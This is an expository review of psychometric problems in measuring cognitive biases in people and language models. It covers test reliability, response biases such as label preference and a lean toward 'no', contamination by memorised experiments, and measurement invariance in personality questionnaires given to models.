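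The objection is strong. A student who never revises an answer would score zero on all 24 questions, and stubbornness is a believable personal trait. The link to openness also fits, because Teovanović interprets it as sensitivity to outside information. Repeating the experiment with the second number openly drawn at random could settle the matter. If the scores reflect willingness to take advice, people should stop moving their answers toward the number, and the differences between people should shrink.

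### What scoring and item choice change

Berthet (2021) is more optimistic in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* and reports reliable measures for six of eight biases. Two of the tests needed no revision after the first study of 157 students. One measured anchoring with 12 questions, using Teovanović's method (reliability 0.68). The other measured neglect of base rates, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case (0.70). Berthet revised the tests of five other biases and tried them on new groups of about 100 people.

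| Bias | Reliability at first | After revision | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.15 | 0.74 | Eight pairs of problems instead of four, with a different story for each wording |
| Overconfidence | 0.36 | 0.81 | Reasoning problems instead of general knowledge |
| Outcome bias (judging a decision by its result) | 0.57 | 0.85 | 24 decisions instead of 10 |
| Hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) | 0.45 | 0.62 | 15 questions instead of 10, and a longer gap before recall |
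| Sunk cost (persisting because of what one has already spent) | 0.35 | 0.08 | New scenarios |

The count of six is generous, because it includes anchoring and hindsight bias, which fall below the usual standard of 0.70 for alpha. Four of the eight biases reach it. The eighth, belief bias, had an alpha of −0.15, and Berthet did not pursue it.

The improvement in framing is the most striking. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.15 should raise its reliability only to about 0.26, so the added length doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the first version, people saw the same problem twice, once framed as gains and once as losses, and could notice the repetition and answer consistently. In the revision, one wording might describe a runaway driverless car and the other a derailing train, with the same numbers. The average effect also grew, from 0.23 to 1.05 standard deviations.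 But a person may feel differently about driverless cars and trains, so part of each score could be a reaction to the story. The new participants were also older and better educated than the students in the first study.

The scoring formula matters as much as the questions. Earlier researchers had taken the absolute difference between a person's answers to the two wordings of a problem. Berthet kept the sign, because framing should push people toward the gamble when the problem describes losses. Suppose someone answers almost at random, choosing 2 and then 4 on a six-point scale for one pair of problems, and 5 and then 3 for the next. The signed differences are +2 and −2, which average zero. The absolute differences average 2, which makes an erratic person look highly susceptible to framing. The absolute score was more reliable in both studies, at 0.50 against 0.15 and 0.81 against 0.74,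 but this is not a reason to prefer it, because people may differ consistently in how erratic they are.

Sunk cost looks like a real case of the 20-unit example, with an effect of 2.99 standard deviations and a reliability of 0.08. But the effect is less impressive than it sounds, because it corresponds to the distance between the average rating, 3.61, and the lowest point of a six-point scale. Anyone who was less than completely certain of the right answer added to it.

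All these figures come from a single sitting. A personal trait should also persist over time, and few researchers have checked whether these biases do. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviews 108 studies. Only 14 of the 78 with several questions per task reported any measure of reliability, and only two tested the same people again. Framing scores from the first and second tests correlated at 0.58 in one of those studies and 0.45 in the other, where consistency within a sitting had been at least 0.76. Anchoring scores correlated at 0.63 between tests. The inventory covers 41 biases but has no conformity task.

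People may still differ in susceptibility in ways that the usual tasks are too crude to detect. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports reliable individual scores in under 100 trials from redesigned versions of tasks in which people must ignore a distracting cue, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. Nobody has yet done the same for classic anchoring, so a person's anchoring score is still weak evidence about that person.

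### Is there a general tendency to be biased?

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor. If biases worked the same way, someone who was more susceptible to anchoring would also tend to be more susceptible to framing, and it would make sense to call that person "bias-prone".

In Berthet's first study no two of the eight biases correlated above 0.22, and two factors together explained only 22% of the variation. This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it appears, because unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. The relation is

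observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

With reliabilities of 0.15 for framing and 0.35 for sunk cost, the two scores would correlate at only about 0.23 even if the underlying traits were perfectly related. The second study is more informative because its framing and outcome bias scores should have correlated at about 0.79 if they reflected the same trait. They correlated at −0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.19.

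Other researchers have found a weak common factor. *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, by Erceg, Galić and Bubić, found in two studies that a single factor described the tasks best but explained only a modest share of the variation. This factor correlated most strongly with numeracy and actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. An earlier study, *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (2016), attributed everything its bias tasks had in common to reasoning ability, confidence, and how sure people needed to be before acting on an answer.

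The choice of tasks also affects the result. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, found a general factor in an established set of six decision tasks, but needed two factors after adding four bias tasks. Kakinohana and Pilati (2023), in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, found anchoring, framing and two other biases in 409 Brazilians and concluded that people susceptible to one bias were not similarly susceptible to another. They inferred this indirectly, from differences in how the biases related to personal values. For example, people who valued independence of thought were less anchored but no less affected by the other three biases.

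The evidence is therefore against a strong general factor. The tasks seem to have little in common beyond skill with numbers and a habit of careful thinking, both of which psychologists can measure directly, without bias tests.

### What this means for ranking models

In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had more than twice the average anchoring index of DeepSeek-R1. The index measures how far these models' answers moved on these questions. Research on people has not established a reliable trait of susceptibility to anchoring on the classic tasks, so the difference between the models cannot be interpreted by analogy with such a trait.

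Comparing effects is sounder, and comparing the conditions that change them is better still. In people, anchors further from the first estimate have more influence up to a point, and Teovanović found no further increase between distances of 60% and 80%. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that numbers people happen to see, without comparing them with anything, have a reduced effect or none. Researchers can test whether a model's answers follow the same pattern. In Huang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o showed an effect more often on questions that asked for a comparison than on those with an unrelated number, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct showed the reverse. GPT-4o looks closer to the human pattern, although the two kinds of question had different scoring rules.

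Even this kind of comparison can mislead if it uses standard deviations. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (October 2025) warns that poor reliability also shrinks the observed differences between groups. Random error leaves the average difference in raw units unchanged but widens the spread of scores, so the same difference amounts to fewer standard deviations. With models the opposite can happen, because when answers are nearly identical, a trivial shift amounts to many standard deviations. Raw units are safer, but comparing people with models also requires the test to work the same way in both, a separate condition called measurement invariance.

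The rankings could still be defended, because it is quite plausible that models have stable susceptibilities even if people don't. A group that includes both a model small enough for a phone and the largest commercial systems is far more varied than a class of students, and more variety raises reliability. Researchers can also give a model the high and low anchors in separate conversations, so that it has no memory of the first when it sees the second, and measure the shift that Weber and Röseler could not observe in any one person.

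To support the reply, researchers would have to repeat the test with new questions, because repeating the same ones removes only part of the error. Suppose models' true susceptibility varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, their individual reactions to particular questions vary with a standard deviation of 20, and single answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 30. A score based on 1,000 shifts measured on one question would have a reliability of 0.06 as a measure of susceptibility on other questions. Spreading the same 1,000 measurements over 100 questions would raise the reliability to 0.84.

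The order of the models would also have to stay the same when the wording and answer format change. In Jhang's results, changing the answer format removed most of the gap between Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b. The order would also have to hold among models of similar ability, on questions about which they are equally uncertain, because otherwise it may show only which models know more. Showing this would take many models. If two halves of a test correlate at 0.7 across 12 unrelated models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and 12 models from the same family would provide less independent evidence.

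## Answers driven by format, wording or memory

A ranking of models can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. If a test always lists the cautious option first, a model that tends to pick the first option will consistently score as cautious. A model can also score as biased without having the bias because it reacts to irrelevant wording or has memorized the published experiment.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

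Some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire. This acquiescence bias is one kind of response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale, one label or one position regardless of the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate from survey research that the size of the acquiescence effect is around 10%.

The usual remedy is to ask about the same trait in both directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" is a sign of neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" is a sign of its absence. An anxious person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as

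x = m + k(trait − m) + response bias + noise,

where x is the answer and m is the midpoint of the scale. For a forward item, such as the one about worrying, k is +1. For a reverse item, such as the one about keeping cool, k is −1. The noise nearly cancels over many items, which leaves

forward average = trait + response bias

reverse average = 2m − trait + response bias.

Adding the two averages removes the trait, and subtracting them removes the response bias:

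response bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − m

trait = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2.

Suppose a respondent averages 4 on both forward and reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3. The trait estimate is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, which is the middle of the neuroticism scale, and the response bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1, which is a lean of one point toward agreement. Using only forward items would have given a score of 4, and using only reverse items would have given 2, because psychologists flip the answers to reverse items before averaging them.

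The same equations show which source explains the differences within a group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the correlation between the averages is negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, both averages rise and fall together and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are unrelated and noise is negligible,

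share of variation due to response bias = (1 + r) / 2,

where r is the correlation between forward and reverse averages.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were commercial, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested in April and May 2026. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation.

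For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so response bias accounts for 9% of the variation between people and 84% between models. Across all five personality traits, the shares were 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowered the correlations, but all stayed positive. Dropping the items that contained negation hardly changed the results, even though language models often mishandle negation and could have misread some reverse items because of it.

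These percentages describe differences between models, so they depend on both how much the models' traits differ and how strong their response biases are. If developers trained every model to have the same personality, even small response biases would explain most of the remaining variation. The models' trait estimates did cluster near the midpoint of each scale, but their response biases were also large in absolute terms and consistently larger than the average person's.

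More capable models had weaker response biases. Among the open models, size made little difference to bias, and no correlation between the two was statistically significant. The commercial models were less biased. Their typical response bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice that person's on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to establish a trend, and the leading companies have since released more capable ones.

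Meyer and colleagues also used 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which resemble the classic bias tests because they are choices between gambles. If the risky option is B in one problem and A in the next, a respondent who prefers risk will switch letters, while one who prefers a letter will not. Across all 29 measures, the models appeared less consistent as the share of reversed items rose (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). On tests with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests it fell to about zero. A high alpha on an unbalanced bias test is therefore weak evidence that models differ in susceptibility to the bias.

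In one of the gambling tasks, the risky option was in one position when the problem involved gains and in another when it involved losses. This flaw matters for framing because a respondent who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as many people do, could choose the same position every time and seem to have a response bias.

### Can a label preference produce a framing effect?

If a model picks option A in the disease problem 80% of the time, whichever programme is labelled A, it takes the sure option in 80% of runs when that option is A and in 20% when it is B. The average is 50%, so the model has no preference for the sure option, but a researcher who always labelled the sure option A would report strong risk aversion.

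Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a sum and a difference to separate preferences from response biases. Applied to this example, they are

preference for the sure option = p₁ + p₂ − 1 = 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0

pull toward label A = p₁ − p₂ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6,

where p₁ is the share of runs in which the model takes the sure option when it is A, and p₂ is the share when it is B. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

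Researchers can remove a label preference from the average by counterbalancing, which means presenting each option equally often under each label and in each position. A framing effect, however, is a difference between two wordings, so a preference for A that is equally strong under both can create one only if the layout changes along with the wording. For example, if the sure option were A in the gain version and B in the loss version, a model that picks A 80% of the time regardless of content would take the sure option 80% of the time for gains and 20% for losses. This would be a framing effect of 60 points, even though the frame has no influence on the model's choices.

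A strong label preference can also hide a framing effect. Suppose that, with no label preference, a model would choose the sure option 62% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. If the model also strongly favored the label A, the S-shaped logistic curve Huang uses to model such choices might give 97% and 92% when the sure option is A, and 8% and 3% when it is B. The gap between gain and loss wording is 5 points in both orders, so averaging the orders gives 5 points instead of 24. Counterbalancing correctly shows that the model has no overall preference for the sure option, but it doesn't recover the full framing effect.

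Models' preferences for particular answer labels have misled researchers about the models' moral views. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They first reproduced an earlier study's results with Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, on 50,000 scenarios. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly every valid answer became (B), and almost all of the model's apparent preferences about whom to save reversed. The earlier study had not spread the groups' characteristics evenly across the two labels, so a preference for a label looked like a preference for a kind of person. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several of the characteristics.

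### When "no" also means doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

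In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions and found that most models also leaned toward answering "no", which people did not. Asked about a colleague's fraud, a model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?". The models showed both biases again in a third study, on everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

A preference for the word "no" can look like omission bias, because "no" usually means doing nothing. *OMIT the Action*, a benchmark by Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), presents 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The friend either waits for the respondent's instruction or will go ahead unless the respondent objects. The benchmark counts a "no" in both versions as omission bias, because those answers leave the deer alive in one version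 and dead in the other, and so don't express a consistent view about killing it. By this measure, omission bias appeared in 6.3% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B. But a model that favours the word "no" would also get a high score.

Adding two questions to the benchmark's pair would separate these explanations.

| Situation | Question | Answer if the model favours inaction | Answer if it favours "no" |
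|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | No | No |
| The friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
| The friend is waiting | Will you leave your friend waiting? | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

A model's lean toward "no" can come from the word itself, its position in the prompt, or a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. With its reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lean toward "no" of 0.91 out of a possible 1, of which 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from its position.

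GPT-5.6-Luna, also with no reasoning, looked almost unbiased when Huang compared opposite yes-or-no questions. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, a bias that a standard counterbalanced test would have missed. The model may tend to affirm but also tend to avoid the word "yes", so that the two tendencies cancel in an ordinary yes-or-no question.

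Huang also found that these pulls were strongest on dilemmas where a model's ratings of the two options showed almost no preference, and that they vanished where the ratings showed a firm one. In *OMIT*, Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it took the perspectives of five schools of moral philosophy. Models answered "no" twice on about 30% of the selected dilemmas and about 12% of a sample of the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that their method finds dilemmas that expose omission bias. But given Huang's finding, a preference for "no" would also be most visible on dilemmas where the models had no firm view.

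Researchers can avoid labels by letting the model answer in its own words. Huang did this and had two other models classify the decisions. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had classified. The decisions also matched the models' separate ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This method would suit a framing test because it removes the labels but keeps the frame.

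The source of response biases is less clear. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and concluded that training for use as a chatbot probably caused both the omission bias and the lean toward "no", because the chatbot version had both biases and the base model had neither. Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, found that some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. Training all chatbots to be agreeable should have pushed them in the same direction.

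### Wording that should not matter, and wording that should

A framing test compares two prompts that differ in more than the frame. Suppose a researcher writes many paraphrases of the gain and loss versions, and within each version, the share of runs in which a model takes the sure option has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across paraphrases. If the researcher uses only one paraphrase of each version, a gap of 14 points could easily arise even if the frame had no effect, because 10 × √2 is about 14. With ten paraphrases of each, the typical chance gap falls to about 4.5 points. Running the same pair of prompts more times does not reduce this error.

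Models can also respond too little to a change in wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 published moral scenarios, which altered the meaning but kept the text similar. In one scenario, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". They collected ratings from 374 people, each of whom saw either the original or the altered scenarios, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur. Centaur is the same Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

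The rating scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones.

| Change in the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
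| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all the scenarios, the change moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Llama's ratings moved by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25, so Centaur's training on human responses to experiments had made little difference. The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors, which makes it less likely that they rated the scenario as if "shave" were a misprint of "shame".

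Changing a few words was enough to show that the models don't judge as people do, even though their near-perfect match on the original scenarios would have suggested that they did. A bias test can mislead in the same way, because its result often depends on a small phrase, such as one saying that an anchor came from a random-number generator. If a model gives the same answer when the anchor comes from an expert, it may be overlooking that phrase, and the test then can't distinguish anchoring from a reasonable use of evidence. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such phrases better.

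Schröder and colleagues attribute the failures to how models generalise, which they think depends more on similar text than on similar meaning. The models may also have memorised people's judgements of the original scenarios. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could make equally small changes to newly written scenarios, where the failures should disappear if they depend on memory.

### Memory of the experiment

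Language models tend to reproduce the patterns that recur most often in their training text, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) note in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. The disease problem and the wheel of fortune appear often in textbooks, lecture notes and blogs, usually with the results and an explanation of the error. This contamination can make a model seem biased if it reproduces the participants' answers, or hide a bias if it reproduces the textbook's advice.

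In August 2024, Hagendorff and colleagues noted evidence that human-like biases, common in the previous generation of models, had largely disappeared from the latest one. They suggested that the tests might now be too easy for models that reason better, or might have leaked into the training data. Results on the original questions can't show which explanation is right.

A model's familiarity with a test may even affect its response bias. Meyer and colleagues measured larger biases on the risk-taking tests than on the personality inventory. They suggest this is because the training data contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, a famous questionnaire might produce more orderly answers than an obscure one without measuring a model's traits any better.

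Researchers can test for memory by changing the original question. For the United Nations experiment, the predictions are as follows.

| Change | If the model is reproducing the published result | If the anchor is affecting its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a new question with the same structure | The shift disappears | The shift remains |
| Keep the question but use 35 and 90 as anchors instead of 10 and 65 | Estimates stay near the published medians, 25% and 45% | Estimates move with the new anchors |
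| Keep the wheel but leave out the number, as a control | Some estimates are still near 45% | There is no anchor to pull estimates up to 45% |

Valencia-Clavijo made the first two changes. He kept the original question to check that the method worked, but did not count it toward the models' scores. The scored questions were about other groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, and used anchor pairs from 10 and 65 up to 35 and 90. Estimates still usually moved toward the anchor, so these six small models were not merely repeating the published figures. But every question was about shares of United Nations members, so there is some chance that the resemblance to the original affected the estimates.

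If a model knows less about the subject of a new question, it may shift its answers more for that reason alone, which would obscure any effect of memory. Once researchers publish new questions, later models may also train on them. Keeping some questions private helps, as does generating new numbers for every run.

A model may also recognise the type of test without having seen the question. If it has read many explanations of anchoring, it may recognise a roulette wheel followed by a request for an estimate, and ignore the wheel's number. Knowing about anchoring gives people little protection, since Weber and Röseler's participants were still anchored after hearing an explanation of the effect. In a model, this knowledge could remove the effect from every test that looks like a psychology experiment, while an old figure in a budget spreadsheet still biases its estimates. To find out, a researcher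 would have to put the irrelevant number into an ordinary task that doesn't look like a test.

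## Measurement invariance: what it takes to measure the same thing in two groups

Suppose people and models take the same anchoring test, and people average 0.4 while models average 0.2. Even if the researcher has balanced the labels, written many paraphrases and used only new questions, the models may be just as susceptible as the people, because the same susceptibility could produce a bigger shift in one group than in the other. Comparing the averages requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

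William Meredith gave a standard definition in 1993, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write as

F(x | ξ = y, g) = F(x | ξ = y) for all x, y and g.

Here ξ is the construct, y is a level of it, g is the group, and F is the probability of a score of x or lower. If the test is invariant, two respondents with the same susceptibility have the same probability of getting each score, even if one is a person and the other is a model. The groups may still differ in average susceptibility, and an invariant test would show that difference at its true size.

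Nobody can observe the true level, so researchers test invariance through a statistical model of the answers. The simplest version has one factor, which stands for the construct:

item score = α + λξ + ε.

An item is a single question or task. The intercept, α, is the expected score of a respondent whose level of the construct is zero. The loading, λ, is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit, and ε is noise. Each item has its own intercept and loading, and invariance requires them to be the same in both groups.

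### How a false difference arises

Suppose a person and a model both have a susceptibility of 0.4, and an item has an intercept of zero. If the item's loading is 1 for people and 0.5 for models, the person scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and the model scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The model looks half as biased as the person, although the two are equally susceptible.

The loadings in an anchoring test could easily differ between two groups, because a respondent's uncertainty about the answer can act as the loading, and a group that knows more is less uncertain.

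Equal scores can also mislead. If the models have an intercept of 0.2, perhaps because they sometimes copy the anchor, the model in the example scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, the same as the person. This match is a coincidence, because if both had a susceptibility of 0.8, the person would score 0.8 and the model 0.6.

Sühr and colleagues point out that such matches are easy to get in personality research. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores often lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A respondent who agrees with everything also scores near the middle if half the items are reversed. A "human-like" average is therefore poor evidence that a model has a human-like personality.

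### The levels of invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, adding one requirement at a time.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other measures, and the size of differences within each group |
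| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average levels |
| Strict | The amount of noise as well | The spread of the groups' observed scores |

If two examiners mark the same exam for different classes and one gives every student five extra marks, a ten-mark gap between two students still means the same in both classes, but the class averages are no longer comparable. The marks then have metric invariance but not scalar invariance. If that examiner also deducts only half as much for each mistake, the gaps aren't comparable either.

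The claim "Models are less anchored than people" compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance. Metric invariance is enough to claim that susceptibility to anchoring is as strongly related to overpaying in a negotiation in models as in people. Response bias can violate either kind of invariance. A tendency to give high answers changes the intercepts if the whole group shares it, and acts like an extra factor if it varies between respondents.

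When invariance fails, either the test works badly in one of the groups or the construct is different there, and the statistics alone don't show which.

### What happened with personality tests

Most of the comparisons between people and models use personality questionnaires, because psychologists know what structure to expect in the answers. The Big Five model, for example, describes personality by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, and human answers to a good Big Five questionnaire fall into five groups, one for each trait.

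Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They first measured how much each respondent tended to agree with both an item and its opposite. To do this, they flipped the scores on the reverse items and took the gap between the respondent's average scores on forward and reverse items. The gap averaged close to zero among 1,015,342 people who answered online, but it was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4 leaned toward agreement more than 89% of people did, which is unusual but still within the human range.

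They then had each model complete a 60-item inventory 100 times, each time as a different persona. No model's answers fell into the five blocks. They measured the mismatch with confirmatory factor analysis, which involves specifying in advance which items belong to which factor and checking how well that structure reproduces the correlations in the data. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, is 1 for a perfect match, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

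Fitting one factor to each trait separately gave an average fit of 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4, which are nearly equal and both inadequate. When Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into three narrower ones, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brings human data close to the usual standard, but the calculation never reached a solution with the models' data.

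Cronbach's alpha did not reveal the poor fit of the one-factor structure. Llama 2's alpha averaged 0.94 when its earlier answers were in its context, compared with 0.87 for people, but its fit was only 0.49.

A comparison of total scores can also miss the problem. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One covers six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other covers "dark" traits such as psychopathy. Honest people should score low on psychopathy, and the two scores correlated at −0.57 in the human sample. GPT-4's answers to the dark items had too little in common to justify a factor analysis, yet its scores for honesty-humility and psychopathy still correlated at −0.24. This is weaker but in the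 right direction, so a researcher might take it as a sign that the questionnaires work for GPT-4. On the six-trait questionnaire, the largest factor in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it reflected the items' wording more than their content.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores rose along with its honesty-humility scores (a correlation of 0.40). That pattern makes no sense as a description of character, though the high cruelty score alone could alarm a developer.

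Neither team could test loadings and intercepts, because that requires a structure that fits each group reasonably well on its own, and the models failed at this configural level.

### Treating each model as one respondent

Both of those studies treated a model as a source of many respondents, whereas more recent work has compared models with one another. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in scores.

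In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (May 2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues looked for a common pattern in how 50 models answered 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, thinking style, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and applied principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This component explained 47.1% of the variation, and the second explained 12.0%. Thirty-two of the questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

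The component seems to be related to whether a model attributes experiences to itself. Models disagreed about many items on such experiences when the prompt left open who was answering, and disagreed less when it told them to answer as a typical human. A score that gave more weight to items with this pattern correlated at 0.864 with the component. Human raters who had not seen the models' answers judged 289 of the items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to be associated with one end of the component and socially desirable items with the other, and the association was stronger for desirability. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the component.

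No human sample answered the same 45 questionnaires, so the 47.1% doesn't show how models compare with people. Plisiecki and colleagues also summarised each questionnaire by its leading factor alone, which favours any response tendency that runs through all of them. But their result makes it hard to interpret a difference between two models on, say, an empathy questionnaire as a difference in empathy. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were almost 12 points apart on the shared component, in a range of about 18 points across all 50 models, so they will look different on many questionnaires.

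Language models sometimes reproduce the human factor structure. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, found that they did so on questions about work performance. They did so less reliably on questions about engagement at work, where the average similarity to the human structure was 0.859, compared with 0.764 for randomly arranged factors. Ten models with scores of up to 0.856 did no better than chance.

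### What carries over to bias tests

These failures show that a test can work well in people and produce a high alpha in models, yet still not measure the same thing in both. That lesson applies to any test, including one for anchoring, although these particular failures may not occur in other tests.

Many personality items presuppose a body or a social life. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties" and leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or only need different questions. Models also often decline to answer such items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a refusal rate near 30% for standard human scales. An anchoring question about the weight of a polar bear doesn't require the respondent to describe itself. An anchoring score is also a difference between two conditions, so a general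 tendency to give high numbers largely cancels out, whereas the same tendency directly affects a questionnaire score.

Unlike personality researchers, anchoring researchers have no well-supported human structure to look for in the models. Röseler and colleagues analysed pooled human data and found that two anchoring questions correlated at only 0.126 on average. If one construct is responsible for that correlation, it accounts for about an eighth of the variation in scores on a typical question. Researchers would have to establish the construct in humans before they could ask whether models share it.

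General searches for invariance studies of people and language models turn up studies of questionnaires on personality, humour and work, but none of anchoring, framing, conformity or any other cognitive bias. A more targeted search might still find one. Two papers from outside personality research don't provide one either. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares generated answers with human ones and states that it does not establish invariance between the two sources. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares scales built from human ratings of comments with scales built from nine models' ratings, so it uses the models as judges of text and does not test them for a bias.

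### What would a population of models be?

A factor analysis needs respondents who differ in the construct. An item's loading is its covariance with the construct divided by the construct's variance. If 400 runs of one model all have the same susceptibility, the covariance and the variance are both zero, and the loading is undefined.

When a model answers each question in a new conversation, nothing connects its 37th answer to one question with its 37th answer to the next, so the researcher could shuffle the answers to each question without losing information. When it answers all the questions in one conversation, the answers may be correlated, but perhaps only because the model can read what it has already written. Peereboom and colleagues used a single prompt for their questionnaires and varied the temperature between runs. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time,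 and they had to leave the model out of the factor analysis. They add that if a model is more like one individual than a population, researchers can't validate a questionnaire on it, just as they couldn't on a single person.

Personas produce the missing variation, but it comes from the experimenter's descriptions. Sühr and colleagues, for example, used a persona of a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. The answers then depend on what the model infers about such a person. Models are good at this kind of inference. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models predicted real people's answers on six psychological scales from their answers on another. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales but exaggerated them. A persona study can therefore find a human-like structure because the model has learned how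 human traits go together. An anchoring study in which half the personas are "easily influenced" would mostly measure how well the model follows that description.

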